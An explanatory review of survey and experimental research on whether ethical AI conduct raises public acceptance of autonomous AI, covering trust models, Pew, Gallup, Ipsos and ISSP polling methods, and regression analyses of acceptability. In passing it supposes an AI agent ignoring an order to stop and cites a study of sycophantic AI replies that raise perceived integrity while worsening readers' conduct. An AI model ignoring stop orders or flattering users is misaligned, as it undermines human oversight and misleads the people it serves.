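# Does ethical behaviour by AI systems change public acceptance of autonomous AI?

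## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

Autonomous AI makes decisions or takes actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, software agents that shop or book travel for their owners, and some systems that reject job applicants or loan requests. Public acceptance means people's willingness to use such AI, let it decide, or support policies that permit it. Surveys in many countries have found unease about it. People's reasons include its unfamiliarity and fears that it will take jobs, that nobody will be able to stop it, or that it will not behave ethically.

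Some people hold that the ethical reason matters most. The public, on their view, mainly doubts that AI will do the right thing, so a visible record of ethical conduct would win acceptance. That sounds like one claim, but it contains three:

1. Ethical doubt is the strongest correlate of concern. When a survey asks people how worried they are about AI, their doubts about its ethics track the answers more closely than their views on jobs, control or anything else.
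2. Showing people ethical conduct raises their acceptance.
3. It raises acceptance more than showing them that the system is competent, offering them control over it, protecting their jobs, or giving them time to get used to it.

Doubt about AI's ethics could be the strongest correlate of concern about AI even if seeing AI behave well changed nobody's mind. Similarly, fear of crashing might separate people who fly from people who refuse, yet an airline that advertised its safety record might sell no extra tickets. A general dislike of AI could lead people both to rate its ethics low and to report a lot of worry, and evidence of good conduct would not change that dislike. Good conduct is also weak evidence about the future, because a system that behaved well in public last year may behave badly next year when nobody is watching. Anyone who suspects a company of staging the good behaviour will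 discount it altogether.

Public doubt about autonomous AI may also be about the people who use it. Summing up Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Ethical behaviour by AI systems would address that worry only if it included refusing to help people harm others.

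Conversely, ethics could rank low among everyone's worries about AI, and seeing an AI system behave ethically could still change people's acceptance because they had never seen one do so.

Surveys can show which factors are associated with concern, but researchers need experiments to find out what changes acceptance. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research on trust and the acceptance of hazards and found that most of it consists of surveys, which give little information about causes. Comparing ethical behaviour with other ways of raising acceptance is harder still, because researchers have to decide how strongly to present each one. A vivid story about a car that waits for a lost child will probably raise acceptance more than one dull sentence on sensor accuracy, but the difference would be due more to the writing than to the ethics.

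### Advising, acting with approval, acting alone

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant only supplies preferences and expertise, and the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent when it needs permission for something risky, and an observer watches the agent work.

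Three degrees of autonomy are enough for reading opinion research: an AI that advises, one that acts after a person approves, and one that acts alone. Feng and colleagues stress that the degree of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the system can do. For example, a developer can build the same agent to ask for approval before every step or to act without asking.

Public opinion differs greatly between these degrees. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of Swiss adults, about 1,500 in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. They asked respondents for the best way to make each of seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, picking applicants for a job interview and releasing a prisoner. The table gives the average over all seven.

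| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can step in | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In 2023, 73% of answers gave AI some part in the decision and under 7% let it decide alone. Counting every answer that gave AI a role as support for autonomous AI would overstate that support elevenfold. The wording of the question also matters a good deal. When Baumann and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be if an AI system made the decision, without listing alternatives, 32% of the 2023 answers were favourable. Researchers use "acceptance" both for tolerating an arrangement and for thinking it the best one, although these are different attitudes.

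The pattern holds even for small errands. In a poll of 1,442 adults, half would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). The most popular task was adding items to a shopping list, which 25% would allow. The pattern also holds among people who know the technology well. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) analysed 1,535 responses from software developers and found that most wanted AI to work as a collaborator, subject to their approval, when coding, testing or running infrastructure.

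People can ignore advice, so bad advice does limited harm, but someone who hands over a decision has to rely entirely on the system. A study that finds people becoming more accepting of AI advice therefore shows very little about whether they would accept AI that acts alone.

### Two accounts of trust

Many researchers use "trust" to mean that kind of exposure. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The paper is about people at work, and it traces trust to three beliefs about the other party: that it has the skills that matter for the task (ability), that it wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit (benevolence), and that it keeps to principles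 this person finds acceptable (integrity).

The last clause complicates any simple appeal to ethical conduct. If a content filter applies the same rule to everyone, only people who approve of the rule will see that as integrity.

Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can learn about someone's principles from third parties but have not yet experienced that person's goodwill. Most people are at that stage with autonomous AI, which favours the ethical view, although this hypothesis is about colleagues and bosses. They also observe that people cooperate with those they distrust if some outside force will punish betrayal. An override button or a strict inspector could likewise lead people to accept an AI they do not trust at all.

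Lee and See's *Trust in automation* adapted this scheme to machines in 2004. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the user. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether someone is using it as they intended. Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence, but the match between process and integrity is loose. A thermostat with a sensible and transparent control rule does well on process, but nobody would call it principled, so a finding about process may not be about ethics.

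They also treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so raising trust does not necessarily increase use. An operator may trust an autopilot and still not switch it on because there is no time or it isn't worth the effort.

A coarser division is enough for the question of ethics and acceptance. Perceived competence is the belief that a system or organisation can do the task well. Perceived integrity, which here includes benevolence, is the belief that it means well, is honest and will do the right thing.

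### Can a machine have integrity?

Siegrist thinks that social trust applies only to people and bodies made up of people. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* summarises the underlying model, in which social trust comes from judging that someone shares one's values and intentions, and confidence comes from past performance. In Siegrist's example, a washing machine may break down, but it will not deceive anyone, because it has no intentions. If that is right, a car's spotless ethical record is only a record of good performance, and any integrity belongs to the manufacturer. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly argues that trust in AI is possible only if the people who design, deploy and govern it act with integrity.

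Philosophers make a related distinction between trust and mere reliance. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats Annette Baier's example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

Researchers who study driverless cars have answered that people ascribe integrity to the cars anyway. An aeroplane has a pilot, but passengers in a driverless car trust their safety to a machine that seems to plan and decide for itself. People readily see moral responsibility in anything that seems to do so. Lee and See acknowledged that although automation has no intentions of its own, people may attribute motives to it as it grows more sophisticated. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which compared perceptions of many kinds of AI, found that people credit some of them with surprisingly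 high moral agency, meaning the capacity to do right or wrong.

Siegrist's point is about what machines are and how people experience them, while the reply is about what people will say they believe, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Since acceptance depends on what people believe, the reply is enough to defend the claim against Siegrist's objection. But it doesn't show what shapes those beliefs. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), users who thought an AI assistant more intelligent also rated its integrity higher. The standardised association between perceived intelligence and integrity was 0.49, compared with 0.65 for ability. A more intelligent product might therefore gain a better reputation for integrity without any change in its ethics.

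Flattery can have the same effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured "moral trust" separately from trust in performance, and AI replies that flattered the reader raised both. The same replies made readers more confident that they were right and less inclined to reconcile with the other person. So conduct that most people would call bad can raise perceived integrity. A proper test has to vary demonstrated conduct, the behaviour that people observe for themselves, and cannot treat high ratings as proof that the conduct was good.

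### One complaint under two headings

Ethics, jobs and control also overlap. If a hiring system marks down applicants from one ethnic group, the complaint is about both fairness and who gets work. If an AI agent ignores an order to stop, the complaint is about both ethics and control. Whoever sorts the answers has to decide how to categorise such complaints.

Suppose 100 people say in their own words what bothers them about AI. Twenty give purely ethical answers, 25 talk about losing jobs, 25 talk about losing control, and ten say something else. The other 20 give mixed answers: ten mention biased hiring, which involves both ethics and jobs, and ten mention systems that ignore orders, which involves both ethics and control. Ethics leads with 40 if a researcher files the mixed answers there, but falls to 20, behind jobs and control at 35 each, if the researcher files them under those headings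 instead. It is safer to let an answer count under two headings, and to fix the rules before reading any answers.

Published work has this problem too. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had people rate AI companies from short descriptions that varied in five features, and found that transparency and benevolence increased trust most. Whether this shows that ethics matters depends on how the features are classified. Following an earlier scheme, Prissé and colleagues put transparency under ability, along with data quality, although they define data quality partly as avoiding human and societal biases. Mayer and colleagues would treat openness as part of integrity or benevolence. Prissé and colleagues also left "ethical behaviour" out of the descriptions because they regarded it as a prerequisite for any company, so their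 experiment could not show how much it matters.

People don't separate reliability from ethical qualities when they talk about trust in everyday speech. In *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), Africans who were asked what trust meant to them tended to combine reliability with honesty, integrity and respect.

### Reading the numbers

Most experiments on this subject randomly assign people to read either about a well-behaved driverless car or a neutral text. With enough people, the two groups start out similar in age, politics and interest in gadgets, so a later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce comes from the text.

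Say everyone then rates their willingness to ride from 1 to 7. The neutral group averages 4.0 and the other group 4.3. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from its group's average. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

d = (4.3 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.2

The same result can be expressed as the percentage of variance in willingness that the text explains. The variance within each group is the standard deviation squared, 2.25. If the groups are equally large, each group's average is 0.15 from the overall average of 4.15, so the variance between groups is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total variance is then 2.2725, of which the text explains about 1%.

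An effect that explains 1% of the variance is almost useless for predicting what any one person will say, but it matters more across a population. If half the public was willing to ride beforehand, and willingness follows a bell curve, a shift of d = 0.2 would raise that share to about 58%.

Surveys often yield much larger percentages of explained variance than experiments, but the two are not comparable. For example, perceived integrity might explain 30% of the variance in acceptance in a survey, while a text about good conduct explains 1% in an experiment. The survey figure includes the influence of anything correlated with perceived integrity, such as a general liking for technology, whereas the experimental figure includes only the effect of the text.

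Small effects also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.2, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group. To distinguish a remedy with d = 0.3 from one with d = 0.2, it needs nearly 1,600 in each. An experiment large enough to show that ethical conduct has an effect may therefore be much too small to show that it has a larger effect than competence or control.

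## What do people around the world say worries them about AI?

Two large surveys of opinion on AI, each covering 37 countries, appeared five days apart in September 2026. The Pew Research Center's report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality, and growing concern about AI in some countries. Gallup's report, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), found that optimism outweighed concern.

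The two results are compatible, because Pew and Gallup asked different questions.

### Why Pew and Gallup differ

Pew had already run a smaller survey in the spring of 2025, asking people in 25 countries how much they had heard about AI and whether its growing use made them more concerned or more excited (Pew Research Center, 2025). It interviewed people by telephone, face to face and online, mostly using national samples. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that a median of 34% felt more concerned than excited, 16% felt more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. (Each median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked on that answer, so the medians need not add up to 100%.) A median of 34% had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all.

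In the 2026 survey, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, and this view was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

In a survey Gallup ran with Microsoft, more adults reported positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). On average, 57% of respondents had never used AI, so most were not judging from experience (ABC Color, 2026, *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA*).

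In the American version of its usual question, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited.

Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe Gallup's trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. The interviewers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many would not choose. One Indian participant said they were "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore replaced the question with a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling.

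That change can reverse a survey's headline result even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 35 are mainly concerned about AI but also see some good in it, 45 are evenly split, and 20 are only excited. Pew's question would record 35 people as more concerned and 20 as more excited, while Gallup's would record 100 people with a positive feeling and 80 with a negative one. Concern leads in Pew's survey and optimism in Gallup's because, in this example, the worried people also feel some hope but the excited people have no worries.

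Gallup also described AI differently. An abstract definition confused people in trial interviews, so in the final questionnaire Gallup explained AI through common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and named tools that people in each country were likely to know. People may well answer more positively after hearing about a helpful chatbot than after hearing about AI's increased use in daily life. Gallup also skipped these questions for anyone who had never heard of AI.

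Pew found concern about AI especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup found a similar pattern. According to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gallup's analysts described a "Paradox of the Worried West," in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to fear more for the future.

### Nervous and excited at once

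The research company Ipsos runs a yearly online survey that also asks about good and bad feelings separately. Ipsos (2026) questioned 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Averaged across the countries, 50% agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 51% agreed that these products and services made them excited. In India, 63% were nervous and 79% were excited, so at least 42% were both.

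People in some countries are more nervous than excited about AI even when pollsters ask about each feeling separately. In the United States, 64% were nervous and 33% excited, and in Canada the gap was wider, at 67% to 26%. Americans are also more worried than enthusiastic when pollsters make them choose between the two.

The enthusiasm elsewhere is probably somewhat overstated. Ipsos warns that in 15 of its 32 countries, respondents are more urban, more educated or richer than the population as a whole. Those 15 include all of the 12 most excited countries except South Korea. Ipsos also found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous and the most positive.

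Stated feelings are also a poor guide to behaviour: 63% agreed that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, draws its charts of global attitudes from the Ipsos surveys of 2022 to 2025, so anyone who cites both publications as evidence for those years is counting the same surveys twice. The report's chapter *Public Opinion* highlights that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous increased to 52%. The share who see more benefits fell back to 55% in Ipsos's 2026 survey, and it was lower than the year before in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed both times.

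### Three uses of AI in 29 countries

General questions about AI don't specify which kind of AI they mean. In Gallup's trial interviews, most people thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". The surveys described so far may therefore measure feelings about chatbots more than feelings about autonomous AI.

The International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes that ask the same questions in their own countries, asked people about specific uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses how some 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered three questions.

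| Question | Scale | Answers counted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How worried are you that machines, computer programmes and AI will take over many human jobs in the next ten years? | 5 points | "Very" or "somewhat" worried | about 60% |
| How comfortable would you be in a driverless car? | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 (uncomfortable) | 57% |
| How comfortable would you be having an operation performed by a robot? | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 (uncomfortable) | about half |

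Bautista and colleagues call worry about jobs the most common of the three reactions, but it leads discomfort with driverless cars by only about three percentage points. That lead depends on how they grouped the answers. If they had counted a 4 on the 0-to-10 scale as uncomfortable, driverless cars could easily have come first, so the ranking means little. All three figures are high, though. Even in Finland, near the bottom of the list, about 43% of people worried about jobs, and in the Philippines, at the top, about 82% did.

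People can be comfortable with some uses of AI and still worry about others, or about what AI may do to jobs. Americans worried more than average about jobs (68%) and were warier than average of driverless cars, but were close to the average on robotic surgery. South Koreans were consistently more comfortable than most with both the cars and the surgery. They are also among the most excited respondents in the Ipsos survey, at 74%, but 55% said AI would make the job market worse, compared with a 32-country average of 40%.

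Bautista and colleagues also found that only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers lies between countries. The rest lies between people in the same country. This is compatible with the gap between Finland and the Philippines because individuals differ so much. For example, if 60% of people are worried, and each worried person is scored 1 and everyone else 0, the variance of the scores is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If countries typically lie 12 percentage points from the average, the variance between them is 0.12² = 0.0144, which is 6% of 0.24. Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which measures variation on another scale, but the result is similar. Countries can therefore differ by 10 or 20 points even when only 5 to 7% of the variation lies between them.

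Knowing that someone is Finnish is little help in guessing whether they worry about jobs, since 43% of Finns do. The model didn't include personal characteristics such as age or education, so it can't show how much of the other 93% of the variation, which lies within countries, they explain. Some of that variation must come from people answering carelessly or differently from one day to the next.

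Countries seem to differ more in enthusiasm than in worry. By the same rough calculation, using Ipsos's country figures, differences between countries account for about 4% of the variation in nervousness and about 11% of the variation in excitement. The contrast between a worried West and an optimistic Asia comes more from Asian excitement than from Western nervousness, and the unrepresentative samples probably explain part of that excitement.

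The International Social Survey Programme surveyed countries at different times, which is a weakness of its data. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ipsos found that nearly all of the rise in nervousness since its first survey came between the 2022 and 2023 editions. A country may therefore look calm because it was surveyed early, so even the 5 to 7% may partly reflect timing. Timing could equally have hidden real differences between countries.

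### What the questions leave out

Survey respondents can choose only from the answers they are offered, so the table shows whether each question let them express each of four kinds of worry.

| Survey question | Jobs | Loss of control | Ethical conduct | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025: more concerned or more excited? | No | No | No | No |
| Pew 2026: effect on jobs and inequality | Yes | No | No | No |
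| Gallup 2026: yes or no to each feeling | No | No | No | No |
| International Social Survey Programme: three uses | Yes | Only mixed with safety | No | No |
| Ipsos 2026: will AI make this better or worse? | Yes | No | Disinformation | No |
| Ipsos 2026: statements about trust | No | No | Bias, data protection | No |
| AI Index 2026: global attitudes | As Ipsos | As Ipsos | As Ipsos | As Ipsos |

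None of these questions lists all four as possible answers, and none lists loss of control as a separate answer. Pew's finding that people expect job losses comes from a question about jobs. It is good evidence that many people expect them, but it doesn't show whether job losses worry them more than AI that lies to them.

The feelings a poll lists as options affect its results. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports a poll that let respondents call themselves "cautious" about AI as well as "concerned". Across all 17 markets, 22% were cautious, 17% concerned, 16% optimistic and 7% excited. In the United States, 26% chose "concerned", about half the share who tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. Most of the gap is more likely due to Pew's lack of a milder option for uneasy people than to the polls' different dates.

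These surveys cover unfamiliarity less well than any other worry. Pollsters ask how much people have heard about AI, whether they understand it or whether they have used it, but don't offer unfamiliarity as a reason for concern. Few people would choose it anyway, since it is awkward to tell an interviewer that you oppose something because you don't know much about it. Comparing countries gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity makes people worry. Japan had the smallest share of people who told Ipsos that they understand what AI is (48%), but also the second-smallest share who felt nervous (31%). In Canada, 66% said they understood it and 67% were nervous.

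However, patterns between countries may not hold for individuals. Rich countries are generally more worried about AI than poorer ones, yet Ipsos found that richer people were less nervous than poorer people. Similarly, familiarity with AI could make individuals less worried even if the countries that use it most are the most worried.

#### Worries in people's own words

Open-ended questions let people name their own worries rather than choose from a list, but researchers then have to sort the answers. The clearest cross-national result from such questions comes from a June 2026 survey by the polling company Public First. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Respondents in advanced economies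 were particularly worried about white-collar and entry-level jobs.

The questions in the table barely cover two of those fears, loss of control and misuse. Public First's respondents worried about more than AI's economic effects, although Pew's 2026 headline alone would suggest that the world's main worry about AI is economic.

Gallup interviewed 48 people in four countries to test its survey questions. The sample is too small to represent those countries, so the interviews show what worries people raise in their own words, but not how common those worries are. Jobs came up repeatedly. A British participant was not worried personally but feared for people early in their careers. A South African participant was proud of ChatGPT, which he called the 15th employee of his company, but uneasy about job losses in South Africa. He also feared losing control and privacy to AI. "This thing is gonna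 kill us", he told the interviewer, explaining that it knows how people think and has all their personal information.

Spontaneous answers have their own biases. People mention what they have recently seen in the news, and they will bring up a worry that requires some knowledge, such as bias in a loan model, less often than one everybody has seen in a film.

### A say over AI, and AI beyond anyone's say

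Worries about control over AI take two forms that call for different remedies. People want to know when AI is involved in something that affects them, and to be able to refuse or overrule it. They also worry about AI that nobody can direct or stop. An opt-out button would address the first worry but not the second.

The personal kind is widespread, at least in its mildest form. In the Ipsos survey, 80% agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it, and 14% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 68% in Japan to 91% in Indonesia. Few statements in the survey won such broad support, and agreement was near its highest even in China and Thailand, two of the countries most excited about AI. Asking for a label is a modest demand, though, and respondents give up nothing by making it. The Swiss and Australian surveys described earlier found majority support for a stronger demand,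 that a human decide or check.

Discomfort with driverless cars is harder to interpret. Bautista and colleagues think their question probably measures worry about safety and transport as well as willingness to give up control. Someone who answers 2 out of 10 may think the car will crash, or may trust the car but hate not having a steering wheel. A single question cannot separate these reasons, and a good safety record would reassure only the person who fears a crash.

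Ipsos asked how comfortable people would be with AI as the main performer of 13 tasks. Average comfort was 71% for online search results and 66% for help with taking restaurant orders, but 51% for recommending medical treatment, 48% for diagnosing an illness and 47% for screening job applicants. Comfort tends to fall as the stakes rise. This may be because people want to keep control of important decisions, or because they think AI is more likely to get hard things wrong.

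There is less evidence on the second kind of worry, that AI will escape human direction. Public First found it among the most common fears, and its respondents spoke of AI that "takes control", which suggests that they meant more than the lack of a button to control it. But the standard international questionnaires barely cover this worry, so nobody can track it from year to year or compare it across countries, as Ipsos can with nervousness.

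### Where ethical conduct ranks

The best comparison in these surveys comes from Ipsos, which asked whether increased use of AI would improve seven things, worsen them or leave them the same over the next three to five years. These are the averages for the 32 countries.

| | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of disinformation on the internet | 27% | 21% | 45% |
| The job market | 29% | 23% | 40% |
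| The economy in my country | 32% | 31% | 25% |
| My job | 40% | 39% | 15% |
| My entertainment options | 48% | 30% | 15% |
| My health | 36% | 42% | 12% |
| The time it takes me to get things done | 57% | 27% | 10% |

Disinformation comes first, five points ahead of the job market. More people expected AI to worsen disinformation than the job market in 24 of the 32 countries. The job market led in seven, including the United States (55% to 54%), and the two were tied in Chile. Many of these leads are too small to mean much in samples of 500 or 1,000 people, so it is safest to call the two worries about equally common. People were less pessimistic about their own jobs than about the job market as a whole. In the table, 40% expected AI to make the job market worse, but only 15% expected it to make their own job worse.

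Whether this is a worry about AI's ethics depends on who produces the disinformation. A chatbot that invents facts adds to it, and so does a person who uses a chatbot to write 1,000 fake reviews. Ipsos's question covers both. Only the first is a fault in how the AI behaves, although an AI that refused to write the reviews would help prevent the second. The Americans polled by Quinnipiac were thinking mainly of the user.

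Another Ipsos result suggests that deception bothers people more than the stakes alone would explain. Of the 13 tasks, people were least comfortable with AI creating political adverts with realistic video, at 38% across the 31 countries where Ipsos asked, which did not include China. Ten points more were comfortable with AI diagnosis, though a wrong diagnosis harms people much more directly than a bad advert. People also said they would mind hidden influence on AI tools. If they knew that advertisers had influenced a tool's answers, 46% would trust its information less, while 19% would trust it more.

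More people trust AI to be fair than the ethical view would predict, since that view assumes the public doubts AI's good character. On average across the countries, 55% said they trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias against any group, and 35% did not. When Ipsos asked the same question about people, 47% trusted them and 45% did not. In Sweden, where trust was lowest in both cases, 33% trusted AI and 24% trusted people. Britain, Australia and New Zealand were among the few countries where respondents trusted people slightly more than AI.

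The 35% who distrust AI on bias cannot be compared directly with the 40% who expect a worse job market, because one figure measures trust and the other measures expectations. Pollsters in these surveys never asked people to choose between an AI that might treat them dishonestly, one that might take their job and one that nobody could stop. When pollsters list an ethical worry alongside jobs, the two rank about equally, but the ethical worry is disinformation or misuse, in which the wrongdoer is often a person.

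## Which worries predict whether people accept a use of AI?

The worry that people name most often may be useless for predicting which uses of AI they will reject. Suppose 100 people consider an AI that picks applicants for job interviews, and 50 reject it. Eighty of the 100 worry about jobs, and 40 of those 80 reject the AI, as do 10 of the other 20. The rejection rate is 50% in both groups, so knowing whether someone worries about jobs doesn't help predict their answer. Fewer people call the AI dishonest, but that worry is a better predictor, because 27 of the 30 people who have it reject the AI, compared with 23 of the other 70.

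Dishonesty may still not be why people reject the AI. If all 30 of those people also call the AI risky, and so do ten others, nine of whom reject it, then 90% of the people who see a risk reject the AI, whether or not they also see dishonesty. Once we know whether someone thinks the AI is risky, knowing whether they also think it is dishonest doesn't help us predict whether they will reject it. Regression makes comparisons like this for several worries at once. It gives each worry a coefficient, the difference in acceptance between people who have that worry and people who don't, when their other worries are the same.

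Researchers can compare people or compare uses of AI, and a worry may predict acceptance in one comparison but not the other. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that Americans broadly accept using AI to identify criminal suspects but strongly oppose using it to watch crowds at protests or polling places. Fear of job loss is a poor explanation for that difference, since neither use threatens many jobs, but it could explain why some Americans dislike both uses more than others do. The review also reports that the leading worry about AI is job loss in India and South Africa and system failure in Japan, but knowing the leading worry isn't enough to tell which uses people in those countries would reject.

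### Five qualities, 100 uses

*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared different uses of AI. In a pilot survey of 120 Americans, the researchers tested 12 qualities that might make a use more or less acceptable, and kept the five that best predicted acceptability: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability.

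The main survey had about 590 participants, chosen to match the American population in sex, age and political affiliation. It covered 100 uses of AI, half of them personal, such as relying on AI for medical advice, and half organisational, such as letting AI decide asylum cases. Twenty of the 100 concerned how people treat AI, for example by insulting a voice assistant. Each participant saw 12 uses drawn at random from either the personal or the organisational half.

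Participants ticked whichever of the five qualities applied to each use, and afterwards rated how acceptable it was on a seven-point scale. About 70 people rated each use. For example, 94% of raters ticked "risky" for a car driven by AI with nobody on board, so it scored 0.94 for risk. It scored 0.03 for dishonesty.

Eriksson and colleagues then predicted the average acceptability of each use from a regression fitted to the other 99. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance, and risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%.

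The other three qualities (dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) therefore add about 22 percentage points together, only part of which is due to dishonesty. But some of dishonesty's influence may already be included in the 69.6%, because people tend to see less benefit in the uses they call dishonest (a correlation of −0.35).

Separate regressions for 40 personal and 40 organisational uses give these coefficients:

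| Quality | Personal uses | Organisational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Creates benefit | +2.72 | +1.05 (not significant) |
| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.99 |

Each coefficient is the predicted change in acceptability, in points on the seven-point scale, if the share of people ticking that quality rose from 0% to 100% and the other four shares stayed the same. Benefit has the largest coefficient for personal uses. For organisational uses, unnaturalness has the largest and dishonesty the second largest, but the two are so close that 40 uses are too few to be sure of their order.

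A quality with a large coefficient explains little of the difference in acceptability between uses if the quality hardly varies between them. Two organisational uses illustrate the calculation. AI in drug discovery averaged 4.89 for acceptability, while AI that determines criminal sentences without human review averaged 1.85.

| Quality | Drug discovery | Criminal sentences | Predicted loss of acceptability |
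|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 42% | 91% | 0.80 |
| Creates benefit | 57% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Dishonest | 11% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Unnatural | 14% | 50% | 0.94 |
| Reduces accountability | 29% | 62% | 0.33 |

The losses add up to a predicted gap of 3.10 points, compared with an actual gap of 3.04. Dishonesty accounts for about a fifth of the predicted gap, and dishonesty and reduced accountability together account for nearly a third. Risk has a smaller coefficient than dishonesty but accounts for more of the gap, because the two uses differ more on risk (49 percentage points) than on dishonesty (28).

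So dishonesty predicts rejection even among uses that people consider equally risky and equally beneficial, which supports part of the ethical view. But the full view is correct only if ethical doubt is the strongest predictor, and it is not clearly the strongest in either group of uses.

### Averages hide most of the disagreement

The 91.4% figure is for ratings averaged over about 70 people, and averaging removes most of the differences between them. In individual ratings, only 36.7% of the variance came from differences between uses. The rest came from some people rating AI more favourably in general than others, from individual reactions to particular uses, and from careless answers. The five qualities therefore account for about a third of the variance in individual ratings (91.4% of 36.7% is about 34%).

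Eriksson and colleagues also tried to predict each of the 7,044 ratings separately. Their simplest model predicted a person's rating of one use from that person's average rating of the other 11. Its predictions correlated at 0.30 with the actual ratings, so it explained 9% of the variance (the square of the correlation). A fuller model added what other people thought of the use's five qualities and how heavily this person seemed to weigh each quality. Its predictions correlated at 0.51, explaining 26% of the variance.

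A court service could use these results to forecast that AI sentencing will be far less popular than AI drug discovery, but not which citizens will object. The results are even less informative about what might change those citizens' minds. The ratings are also moral judgements, and Eriksson and colleagues note that they have not yet established how such judgements relate to what people go on to use or vote for.

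### Whose dishonesty?

The ethical view is about how AI behaves, but "dishonest" in this survey describes the whole action, including what people do with the AI. Participants ticked "dishonest" most often (95%) for a company that feeds an AI false data to make it produce biased results. They also ticked it often for using AI to make an online dating profile more attractive (84%) and for deceiving an AI about its intended use (78%). In all three cases, a person or a company does the deceiving.

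In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, the journal version of the study, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the 20 items about treating AI. Participants rejected deceiving an AI or forcing it to do things, but readily accepted shutting it down. The researchers attribute this to people judging the human's conduct, and regarding lying and coercion as wrong whoever the target is.

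People's objections to machines that act alone often don't include dishonesty. Only 3% ticked it for a driverless car, 3% for AI that runs the electricity and water supply, and 1% for AI that manages someone's personal finances. If the coefficients were causal, persuading everyone that driverless cars are honest would raise the cars' acceptability by about 0.03 points (1.16 × 0.03), while halving the share of people who call them risky would raise it by about half a point.

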